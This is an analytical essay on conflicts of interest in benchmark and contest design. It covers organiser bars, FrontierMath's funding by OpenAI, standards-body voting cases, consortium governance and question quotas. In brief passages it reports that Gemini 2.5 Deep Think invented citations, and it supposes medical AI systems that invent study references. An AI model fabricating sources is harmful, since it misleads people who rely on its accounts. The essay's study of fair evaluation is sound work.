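Running every problem removes one important power, since nobody can pick the problems that suit Golem. The conflict of interest remains, because the organisers still ran the machines and were left with about 20 problems on which the solvers disagreed. A third solver, Eldarica, "comfortably won" the preliminary overall ranking, ahead of Golem and Theta. Barring Golem and Theta would have removed two of the eight ranked entrants, a large loss when a program does most of the marking.

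### Sitting out for a year

Rotating organisers spreads the burden of barring them from competing, because an expert can organise for a year and then compete again while someone else takes over. However, contests often rotate their organisers slowly. Marijn Heule helped to organise every edition of the SAT Competition from 2018 to 2022, and *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) shows that he was an organiser again that year. He was still an organiser in 2025, when two of his three fellow organisers were new. A rule that bars organisers only from the contest they are running can therefore keep someone in his position from competing for most of a decade.

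Former organisers may also have seen some of next year's problems. Of the 400 problems in the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition, 116 (29 per cent) were submissions left over from earlier years. An organiser who had stepped down in 2024 could have seen them before current entrants did, unless they were already public. The Model Checking Contest avoids this by publishing its new models as soon as testing starts. AI benchmarks often use the same hidden questions for years, so a former designer should not compete until those questions are published or retired.

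People also need to know the rule before they agree to serve. In early April 2026, the SAT Competition's rules page listed only "TBA" under "Participation of the organizers". Cayden Codel, an organiser in 2025, had worked with two collaborators on the system that won the parallel track that July. SAtRes, the research group behind the entry, does not mention whether he was still an organiser. A one-year bar would have allowed his entry if he had stepped down. The same system was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track, so a bar on the whole team would have left that track without a qualified entrant.

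### Person, team or employer

A ban on competing can cover the organiser alone, the organiser's team or everyone with the same employer. "Team" here means anyone who wrote an entry with an organiser in the previous contest. The table shows how much the choice matters by applying each version to the 2025 SAT Competition and to an AI laboratory whose evaluation group designs a benchmark. The competition's *Organizing Committee* page lists Codel and Heule at Carnegie Mellon University, Fazekas at the Technical University of Vienna and Ashlin Iser at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

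| Who is barred | Effect on the 2025 SAT Competition | Effect on the AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Only the four organisers stay out | The evaluators stay out, but the laboratory's model competes |
| The person and their team | Fazekas's former team-mates also stay out, which removes the winner on formulas with no solution and MallobSat, the winner of the parallel track | The model competes if its builders did not work with the evaluators on the last entry |
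| Everyone with the same employer | MallobSat stays out because one author works in Karlsruhe, but Fazekas's former team-mates in Freiburg can enter their own solvers | The model goes unranked |

Academics often work closely with people at other universities and may have little to do with colleagues at their own. Carnegie Mellon has little to gain from a medal for one of its research groups. Barring the person and their team therefore suits academic entrants better than barring the employer, though losing even one team matters in a field this small. An organiser who can't do without the team's system could bar the person and run the system unranked.

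A team bar also needs a list of who is on each team. SMT-COMP requires every entrant to name its current authors and their institutions. CASP's registration form records each group's leader and members, and its *Registration Instructions* generally allow a person to join only one regular group and one automated one. CASP can disqualify extra groups if it finds "no valid difference between them", which makes it harder to get around a limit by registering under a second name. The organiser should also ask who left the team recently, because the 2025 entries do not list Fazekas as an author.

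### A laboratory with its own evaluation group

Suppose an AI laboratory has 2,000 employees, and 20 of them work in an evaluation group that designs a benchmark. The group has its own manager, and its members never train models. A rule that bars only individuals from competing achieves nothing here, because the company is the entrant and the 20 evaluators were never going to enter a model of their own.

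A rule that bars only the benchmark's design team from competing relies on the company's assurance that the team is separate from the people who train its model. The separation may be real, and it can keep hidden questions from reaching those people, but outsiders can't easily check it. Both groups also answer to the same executives, and the designers, as employees, still have a stake in the model's success.

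For companies, the bar on competing should therefore apply to the employer, including its parent company and subsidiaries. The laboratory can still publish its benchmark and report its own model's score as an unranked entry. This leaves a leading model out of the ranking, and some laboratories may build fewer benchmarks if they cannot claim first place on them. That would matter because developers produce many popular benchmarks. The rule would have done little harm to OpenAI's GDPval, on which a rival's model came first, since OpenAI's own scores could have appeared on the same page without a rank.

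The same rule could ruin a shared benchmark. If five leading developers each lend one expert to help write it, and the organiser then bars the experts' employers, none of the five can appear in the ranking. There are two ways out:

- The organiser keeps the models and limits the people. The five experts can comment on public examples and draft rules, but they do not see, choose or score the hidden tasks.
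- The organiser uses a bar by track. Each expert writes one of five subjects, and that expert's employer goes unranked in it. Any two of the five models can then still be compared on the three subjects that neither employer helped to write.

Keeping the experts away from the hidden tasks is safer and much easier to explain to readers. Barring each developer only from the tracks its experts write questions for is justified only when nobody outside the developers can write them. It also requires experts in different subjects to keep their questions from one another, since otherwise each company could learn about the questions in all five subjects.

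## Paying for a benchmark and owning it

A benchmark designer with no AI system of its own to test can still depend on money from a developer whose systems it assesses. Epoch AI, a non-profit that researches trends in AI, was in this position when it designed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI paid for the main set. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not name OpenAI as the sponsor.

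### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had the statements and solutions for all of them except a planned held-out set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore stop its competitors from seeing problems that might be used to compare their models with its own.

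Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25 per cent of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025). Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

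In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements to prevent leaks, and the contractor believed most of them expected the problems to stay private. Other forum users objected that a developer could use the problems to guide its research, which some contributors might not have wanted to help.

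Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He wrote that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access, that Epoch should have negotiated harder, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Within days, Epoch published a fuller account, acknowledging that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, later wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked. Although the contract kept Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly, Epoch was responsible for leaving contributors unaware that any AI company was involved.

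OpenAI's Nat McAleese replied that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. His claim went further than the verbal promise, which covered only training, but outsiders could not check it.

### Whether the access raised OpenAI's scores

Besiroglu had assured readers that a held-out set "unseen" by OpenAI allowed independent checks. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing that set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer pointed out a deeper flaw. Since OpenAI would see the problem statements, it could pay other mathematicians to solve them, which no rival could do. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but Romer was right that withholding only the solutions is weak protection.

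Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's 25 per cent was probably an upper bound, reached with a version that used more computing power. Glazer said that a smaller model, o3-mini, scored 11 per cent in Epoch's own test, while the higher of OpenAI's two figures was at least 25. He did not know why, but suggested extra computing, tools or a majority vote over many attempts. The gaps between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores are therefore poor evidence that access to the problems helped.

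A more direct check is to compare a model's results on the two kinds of problem. OpenAI commissioned both FrontierMath's main set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder set, Tier 4. The figures below come from three Epoch posts, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| OpenAI model | Set | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withheld them |
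|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, Epoch withheld the statements of 20 problems as well as their solutions, which answers Romer's objection. OpenAI's models did better on those problems than on the ones OpenAI could see, the reverse of what cheating would produce. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting". However, the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage from seeing the others. Running rival models on both groups would show how much easier they are.

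On Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction an advantage from access would produce, but Epoch found it was not statistically significant. With only 53 withheld problems, the margin of error on the gap is about 15 percentage points. Epoch would have needed roughly 160 to distinguish a ten-point gap from chance. The results make a large advantage from access unlikely but can't rule out a small one. They also predate June 2026, when Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

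Exclusive access also hurt OpenAI. Sevilla acknowledged that it had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models", so even a record score earned honestly looks doubtful. Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models in any case, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent for that model.

### Terms to settle before taking the money

Most of the trouble came from particular clauses, which a designer can negotiate even if a competitor is the only available sponsor.

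| Term | FrontierMath's main set | Safer term |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the problems | The designer owns them, whoever pays |
| Access | OpenAI sees every statement and most solutions, while rivals see public samples | No competitor sees hidden tasks, or all get the same access |
| Use | A verbal promise not to train on the problems | A written ban on training, choosing between model versions and commissioning similar problems |
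| Publication | Epoch may test any model and publish the results | The same, with no right for the sponsor to delay or veto results |
| Payment | Not covered in Epoch's account | A fixed fee that does not depend on any score |
| Naming the sponsor | Only with OpenAI's permission | The designer may name the sponsor to anyone from the day they sign |

The clause on use needs careful wording because a developer can exploit a benchmark without training on it. The developer could score 50 trial versions of a model on the hidden problems, keep the best one and truthfully report that it never trained on those problems. Picking the best of many attempts inflates the score, as it does on a leaderboard.

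Even a written ban is hard to enforce, because the breach would happen inside the company. It's safer for the designer to keep the problems and run the test when a sponsor asks for its model's score. The sponsor may then offer less money, because it gives up quick feedback during development.

Ownership has longer-lasting effects than the other terms. An owner can refuse rivals access years later, so a designer that has sold the rights can't fix the inequality by changing its own policy. In June 2025, Sevilla promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer fair access to them, but that promise could not cover the existing set or Tier 4.

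Freedom to publish can protect an evaluation's findings even when the developer pays for it. Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* but left Epoch in editorial control. Google's model scored a record 29 per cent on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, and Epoch disclosed alongside the results that OpenAI had far wider access to the problems than other developers. The evaluation also reported that Google's model invented citations and failed two older olympiad problems in all ten attempts at each. This is only one report, but it includes findings that Google probably would not have chosen to publicise.

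Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has published stricter rules on payment than Epoch. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks for a fair market fee and refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Otherwise, a company could pay a modest fee for the test and reward a favourable result with a large grant. Apollo also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

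Rules like these work as well for benchmark designers as for evaluators, but an evaluator on a flat fee may still go easy on a client in the hope of a second contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests paying at agreed milestones, such as the delivery of the evidence. It would also bar any bonus for finding more failures, since that would reward evaluators for harsh verdicts.

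### What Epoch changed

In June 2025 Epoch committed to keeping ownership of its future benchmarks and to giving AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing a benchmark or by selling access to any company on the same terms. It also promised to tell every contributor who was paying, without being asked, and to name the funders whenever it released a benchmark.

*FrontierMath: Open Problems* follows the fee model. It consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, each with a *verifier*, a program that checks a proposed solution. Epoch AI owns the benchmark, and a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot. Anyone can buy the verifiers, and when Epoch announced the pilot, it promised to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed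 the problem, and they share the right to publish it.

OpenAI's rivals can buy access to the benchmark on the same terms as OpenAI, so they have less reason to complain than before. But according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was still the only buyer when the full benchmark launched in July 2026, which means Epoch again depends on OpenAI for this income.

Releasing a benchmark publicly avoids that dependence. In September 2026, Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Fifty of them came from a collection that Google had already put into Lean. Publishing the problems is safe because nobody has the answers yet. A designer of ordinary exam questions can't do the same, because those questions have known answers.

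Epoch AI now discloses, beside the scores on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, that OpenAI funded the benchmark and "has exclusive access to a subset" of it. The page also links to a conflict of interest statement. Epoch's *Funders* page lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its past and present clients. For each project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it a modest stake in the industry's success.

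### Who else could pay

A designer that can turn down a sponsor can more easily get good terms. Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the danger of depending on sponsors. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and *Key Institutional Considerations* recounts that a bank could switch agencies if it was denied a top rating. This gave agencies a reason to be lenient. Many top-rated securities contained risky mortgages, and investors who had trusted the ratings lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

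The banks had power because they chose their raters as well as paying them. A developer has similar power if it can shop around for a designer whose test suits its model. Outsiders can check a benchmark result by repeating the test in days, while a bad rating may come to light only when borrowers default. They lose that check if the sponsor owns the tasks and won't share them.

Several developers could instead pay into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each large company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. As a warning, they cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of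 fraud.

Koivula and Tlaie have safety assessments in mind, but a benchmark fund could be far smaller. Epoch's list of funders includes a $200,000 gift to pilot a new benchmark. A pool would stop any one developer from owning the tasks or threatening to cut off the money. But contributors would still share some interests, such as a preference for tests that make current models look capable, and a company could leave a voluntary pool after a bad result.

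A compulsory levy solves the problem of companies leaving. After Enron's collapse, the United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of listed companies. By law, listed companies and securities brokers must pay its fees, and a government regulator approves its budget. The levy pays only for this supervision, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. An AI levy on the same model would fund a body that checks benchmarks, but developers could still sponsor the benchmarks.

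Benchmark designers can't impose a levy, but they can ask for all the money in advance. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board for six years. The board hears appeals against Meta's decisions on what users may post. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, although the board relies on the company for further funding. A developer could place a benchmark's whole budget with a third party before anyone writes a question.

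The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Its research and review committees assess projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. Because the regulator and the companies it regulates want different things, neither can easily steer the institute towards its own view. For a benchmark, a government institute and several developers could share the cost, with one panel choosing the tasks and another reviewing the results. However, two panels need twice as many experts without conflicts of interest, and joint funding doesn't protect the Health Effects Institute if either side stops paying. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends models like this for their structure, but does not measure whether they make findings more accurate.

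With philanthropic funding, no competitor pays for the benchmark, but one dominant sponsor can replace another. In Epoch's list of donations of $70,000 or more from 2022 to October 2026, the stated amounts total about $50 million, of which about 96 per cent came from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving. This is a much milder problem than OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath, because a foundation has no model in the ranking. A designer should still ask whether a donor holds shares in a developer, and what would happen to the benchmark if the donor lost interest.

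Fees for access work best when many buyers pay small amounts. A designer with one large customer has a reason to keep it happy, even if the price list is open to all. Fees also favour rich developers over university groups, although a designer could charge developers according to their size, as the International Accord on safety in clothing factories does with the brands that fund it. For a benchmark with hidden answers, the designer should sell test runs and keep the answer key private.

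Governments already pay for some of this work. According to an Epoch post copied by Lightnews, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's problems, while the UK AI Security Institute funded Epoch's evaluations. This kept OpenAI's money out of the testing, but OpenAI still owned the problems. Public budgets can also change with the government. A public body with little to spend could do more good by paying for only the held-out set, which would cost less than the whole benchmark and prevent any developer from owning the tasks used to check everyone's scores.

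## Writing the rules with competitors on the committee

Many of the people who know enough to write a benchmark's rules work for developers. Technical standards bodies have the same problem. A committee that writes safety rules for boilers needs engineers who make boiler parts, so it can't simply exclude manufacturers. Standards bodies let competitors vote but limit what any one group can decide alone. A benchmark committee could do the same when deciding how many attempts a system gets or whether it may search the web.

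### Limits on any one group

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards and sets the procedure they must follow, the Essential Requirements. The 2025 edition (ANSI, 2025) still applied in 2026, when ANSI gave accredited organisations until 9 March to confirm that they complied with it (ANSI, 2026).

The procedure starts with openness. The organisation announces its project, and anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. It can't charge fees that keep people out, restrict voting to members of some association or set unreasonable technical qualifications.

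The voting committee should also balance its *interest categories*, which are classes of members with a similar stake. The organisation must consider at least three: producers, users and general interest. Under the historical thresholds ANSI gives, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for a safety-related standard, or a majority on a committee for any other standard. A member's category usually depends on their employer or sponsor, so a consultant who represents a manufacturer counts as a producer.

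A group can also dominate a committee without having the most seats, for example if one company's engineers write every draft. ANSI therefore bars any person, organisation or category from using superior "leverage, strength, or representation" to shut out other views. However, nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

The draft then goes out for public comment. The organisation must try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. Committee members see any unresolved objections and may change their votes. In ANSI's example of a valid vote, more than half the committee takes part, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no approve. Anyone harmed by a procedural failure can appeal to the organisation and then to ANSI.

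Written answers are probably the easiest part for a small benchmark to copy, because they need no extra experts. Public comment is also easy, if it covers the rules and some sample tasks but not the held-out set. Appeals are harder in a small field because they need people who can judge the original decision impartially.

The balance requirement is less strict than its thresholds suggest. ANSI can approve a different formula; otherwise, an unbalanced committee must look for the missing members. A committee that searches for users and finds none may be able to continue without them. AARST's *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026) apply the one-third limit in a small field, protection against radioactive radon gas in buildings. AARST also limits the size of its committees so that they can decide quickly, which makes each missing volunteer matter more.

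### Voting by country

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) give votes to countries instead of interest categories. ISO (2026) announced that a single rulebook for both would take effect on 5 October 2026. Each country's standards body must consider all the relevant interests in its country. The experts who draft a standard act in a personal capacity, even though a national body appoints them.

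ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge whether the committee has reached consensus. They must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but the opponents have no veto.

A draft passes the formal vote if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries that participate actively in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments. A benchmark committee could usefully copy the rule on technical comments, because it makes a competitor who opposes a draft give a reason that others can check.

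National voting stops a country with many developers from outvoting the rest, but it does not cap the number of experts who work for developers. A company with offices in six countries could have employees advising six national bodies. The process is also slow, since a project has up to 36 months to reach approval and can get a 12-month extension. Baack and colleagues counted 139 models released by eleven AI developers in 2025, so a benchmark that took three years to approve could be obsolete when it was published.

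### How a competitor used the boiler code

Balanced voting protects the writing of a rule, but a competitor can also gain from how someone interprets it. The best-known cautionary case involves the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose boiler code 46 US states had adopted. The code required a device that cuts off a heating boiler's fuel before the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) dominated the market for these devices. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short time delay, so bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important M&M customer.

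The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) recounts what M&M did next:

1. John James, an M&M vice president, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met its chairman, T. R. Hardin. Hardin worked for an insurer whose controlling owner, ITT, bought M&M within the year.
2. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer, and another M&M vice president sent it under his own name.
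3. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin received the question he had helped write. By treating his reply as "unofficial", he avoided having to consult the other members.
4. Hardin wrote that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water stayed above the danger point. This ignored the option of mounting the device higher. An ASME employee signed the reply and sent it on the society's stationery without checking it.
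5. M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

Hydrolevel demanded a correction in 1972. ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Hydrolevel's customers remained wary. After a newspaper covered the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated but did not discover James's role, and it concluded that its officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

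Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything for salvage value except the lawsuit. M&M settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. The trial court ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, but an appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated.

The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. Five justices held that a standards organisation is liable under antitrust law when people who appear to speak for it use its reputation to restrain competition, even if it neither approved nor gained from their conduct. The majority reasoned that only ASME could take systematic precautions, and that a more lenient rule would reward it for not knowing what its volunteers did. The dissenters pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code, and warned that it might stop answering them to protect itself.

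ASME began publishing all written technical questions about its codes, along with the interpretations it gave in reply. While reviewing these answers for publication, it found a few that needed correction. ANSI now requires every accredited organisation to have a policy on interpretations.

A developer might ask a benchmark's organisers whether a system that runs ten copies of itself and picks the most common answer has used one attempt or ten. The organisers' reply could disqualify a rival, and a cap on developers' votes would not prevent a biased reply if one person can write it alone. The organisers should have someone with no tie to a developer approve each reply, and should publish it before releasing the next scores.

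### Packing a vote

An open vote brings a different risk, because a company can recruit voters. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980, its members were due to vote on approving plastic tubing for electrical wires. Almost all such tubing was then steel. One of the association's expert panels had approved the plastic version, and final approval needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

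According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel tubing for wires, brought in 155 of them, including employees from unrelated divisions and a sales director's wife. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, everyone else favoured it by 390 to 164.

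The association's board rejected an appeal on the grounds that the steel companies had "circumvented" the rules but not violated them. The plastic manufacturer sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The jury accepted that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, and there was some scientific reason to worry about toxic fumes. Allied argued that its campaign deserved the same legal protection as lobbying a government, but the Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. It held that obeying a private association's rules is not enough if those rules fail to stop members with a financial interest from biasing the process.

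This was possible because the process was open and had no cap on votes. An AI benchmark has the same weakness if anyone who joins its mailing list can vote on a rule change. The organisers can keep the discussion open to everyone but fix the list of voters before a proposal appears and give each organisation one vote.

### When nearly every member competes

ANSI's model assumes that enough users and independent experts will take part. Industry benchmark consortia often have few of either. MLCommons runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and AILuminate, a safety benchmark. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists these terms, with fees that were due to rise in June 2025:

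| Member | Yearly fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | Yes |
| Academic, after six months as an individual member | None | Yes |
| Non-profit or government body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | No |
| Non-profit or government body with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | No |
| Individual | None | No |

Paying members also owe a joining fee equal to a year's dues. ANSI's rules would not allow a consortium to tie votes to membership in this way. The terms exclude government bodies and non-profits from voting, though many of them have no system to enter. Free membership for academics partly makes up for this, but the terms don't limit the companies' share of the votes.

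Working groups with two co-chairs each maintain the benchmarks, according to slides from MLCommons. The *MLPerf Training Working Group* page lists chairs from Meta and NVIDIA, and credits the NVIDIA chair with influencing the rules since 2018. NVIDIA sells chips that MLPerf tests. Kanter (2024), in *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*, also thanked a departing chair from NVIDIA who had led the group on power use. Members elect the chairs and the board, and Kanter explained in an earlier call for votes that people are generally members through their employer. MLCommons could reduce the overlap between rule-makers and competitors by reserving one chair in each group for someone whose employer enters no system.

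The AILuminate group is open to non-members, while the MLPerf training group admits only members and affiliates, with affiliates taking part as silent observers. Open access suits a safety benchmark because outsiders may notice harms that developers overlook. However, those outsiders don't get the voting rights that come with membership.

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) writes benchmarks for database systems. Under its *Bylaws of the Transaction Processing Performance Council* (2023), each full member appoints one director. Universities, governments and other bodies that sell no computer products can attend meetings as associates but must join as full members to vote. A company and its subsidiaries share one board seat, while an affiliate in which it owns half or less can have its own seat. If an AI consortium used this rule, Google and Anthropic could have separate seats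 even though Google owns part of Anthropic.

Most TPC decisions need the votes of two-thirds of the directors present and voting, and approving a benchmark is not among the listed exceptions. A meeting is valid if a third of the directors attend, or seven if that is fewer. On a board of 21, seven directors could meet and five of them could pass a change. Amending the bylaws requires the votes of two-thirds of all the directors, which would be a safer threshold for any rule that could decide who wins.

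The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), known for its processor tests, is also a consortium in which computer companies help write the benchmarks they compete on. This can work because the companies are rivals. A rule that favours one company's chips hurts the others, which have the votes and expertise to stop it. Members of these consortia also check one another's results. Rivalry protects much less against a rule that suits most members at the expense of a newcomer or the public.

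### A committee with 15 seats

Suppose a committee is writing a benchmark for AI systems that advise hospital doctors. It has 15 seats and treats the benchmark as safety-related, so it follows the one-third cap. Five seats go to developers, five to hospitals as users, and five to academics as the general interest. The committee uses ANSI's example of a valid vote.

If everyone votes yes or no, a rule needs ten of the fifteen votes, or two-thirds, to pass. The developers can't pass a rule without five votes from other members, and they can't block one that the other ten members all support. The table compares this with two other sets of rules.

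| Rules | Most seats developers can hold | Other votes they need to pass a rule | Can they block a rule alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No category above a third, two-thirds must approve | 5 | 5 | No |
| No category with a majority, two-thirds must approve | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| No category above a third, no more than a quarter against, as at ISO and IEC | 5 | 7 | Yes |

If one academic abstains, the result in the first row changes. Only 14 votes count, and nine votes to five is a 64 per cent majority, so the five developers can now block the rule.

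The developers can also pass a rule alone if the other members don't vote. Eight members must take part, but abstentions count towards the eight, so five developers voting yes and three hospitals abstaining are enough if nobody else responds. The committee could prevent this by requiring ten yes votes whatever the turnout, although every absence would then have the same effect as a vote against.

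Too few volunteers in one category cause a bigger problem. With three categories and a one-third cap on each, the categories must be equal in size. If only two hospitals volunteer, the committee can have only six members and has to turn away three developers and three academics. If it keeps all 12 volunteers, a rule needs eight votes and the five developers can block it.

If two of the academics also drop out, the committee has five developers, two hospitals and three academics. A rule then needs seven votes. The developers can pass a rule with two other votes, and any four developers can block one.

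A fourth category would make the cap easier to meet. The committee could have five developers, four academics, three hospitals and three testing laboratories. ANSI allows extra categories, including testing laboratories, insurers and regulators, but not if their purpose is to avoid the balance requirement. Another option is to cap votes instead of seats. If only two hospitals joined, each category would get two votes, and every volunteer could still take part in the discussion.

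The count also depends on who is independent. Suppose two of the five academics on the full committee receive grants from developers. ANSI requires members to disclose such funding so that the organisation can decide whether it changes their category. If those two count as developers, developers hold seven of the 15 seats and can block any rule.

### Interests that producers share

A cap on votes limits what developers can do alone, but they can still ally with other members. All five developers might prefer an easy test, since a score of 95 per cent looks good in advertising. Hospitals that have bought these systems may also welcome high scores, which would make the purchase look wise. Together the two groups have ten votes, enough to pass an easy test even if every academic objects.

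Developers can also share an interest in keeping certain tests out of the benchmark. If every system invents references to medical studies, no developer gains from measuring how often this happens. The other committee members can propose such a test, but they may not know about the problem, and patients have no seat on the committee in this example.

Interest categories also give little protection to new companies, because competitors fall into the same category. Hydrolevel and M&M were both producers, as were the makers of plastic and steel tubing. If five established developers hold all the producers' seats, a start-up with an unusual system has no vote and can only comment, object and appeal.

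The committee can reduce these risks by deciding how hard the test should be before anyone knows how their own system will do. For example, it might agree to replace the draft tasks if any current system solves more than half of them. Someone with no system in the ranking should test the current systems on the draft tasks, because a developer could make the tasks look harder by entering a weak version of its own system. Members with no tie to a developer could also make the final decisions on difficulty and on which failures to measure, after hearing from the developers.

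## Taking test questions from competitors

Competitors may be the best source of a benchmark's questions even when they have little say over its rules, because few other people know which problems are hard. But a team that supplies questions can pick ones that suit its own system, and it sees them before its rivals do. Contests in automated reasoning accept questions from competitors anyway and limit how much any one team can gain.

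### A quota for every team

Under the SAT Competition's 2026 rules, each team in the main track must supply 20 logical formulas that no earlier competition has used. At least ten must be hard enough that MiniSat, an older solver, can't solve them within a minute, but easy enough that the team's own solver can solve them within an hour. On the competition's *Benchmarks* page, the organizers also ask for a short public document on where each family of formulas came from.

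The quota dates from 2017. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021) explain in *SAT Competition 2020* that it lets the organisers test solvers mostly on formulas the developers have not seen, and that it builds a public collection for later research.

The upper limit on difficulty keeps out formulas that nobody can solve, but it also means that a team's own solver can solve at least ten of the formulas it submits, while its rivals' solvers might not. The organisers therefore limit how many formulas they use from each contributor.

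In 2020, 27 people submitted 1,260 formulas, and one of them sent 393. The organisers removed the 248 that MiniSat solved in under ten minutes. They then drew at most 14 per person at random, aiming for seven with a solution and seven without. They dropped eight more at random to leave 300 new formulas, then added 100 from earlier contests. No contributor supplied more than 3.5 per cent of the final 400.

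Even a share that small can decide a close competition. Armin Biere, whose team won the main track with Kissat, had submitted 187 formulas, and the draw picked 14 of them. Kissat solved 264 formulas, 11 more than the runner-up, so Biere's 14 could have decided the result, though nothing suggests that they did.

In 2025, the limit was 20 formulas per participant, or 5 per cent of the set, according to Codel and colleagues. The SAT Competition (2026) released its program for compiling the problem set on 17 March, a month before teams had to submit formulas. Publishing the program early makes it harder for organisers to adjust the selection to favour a particular team's submissions.

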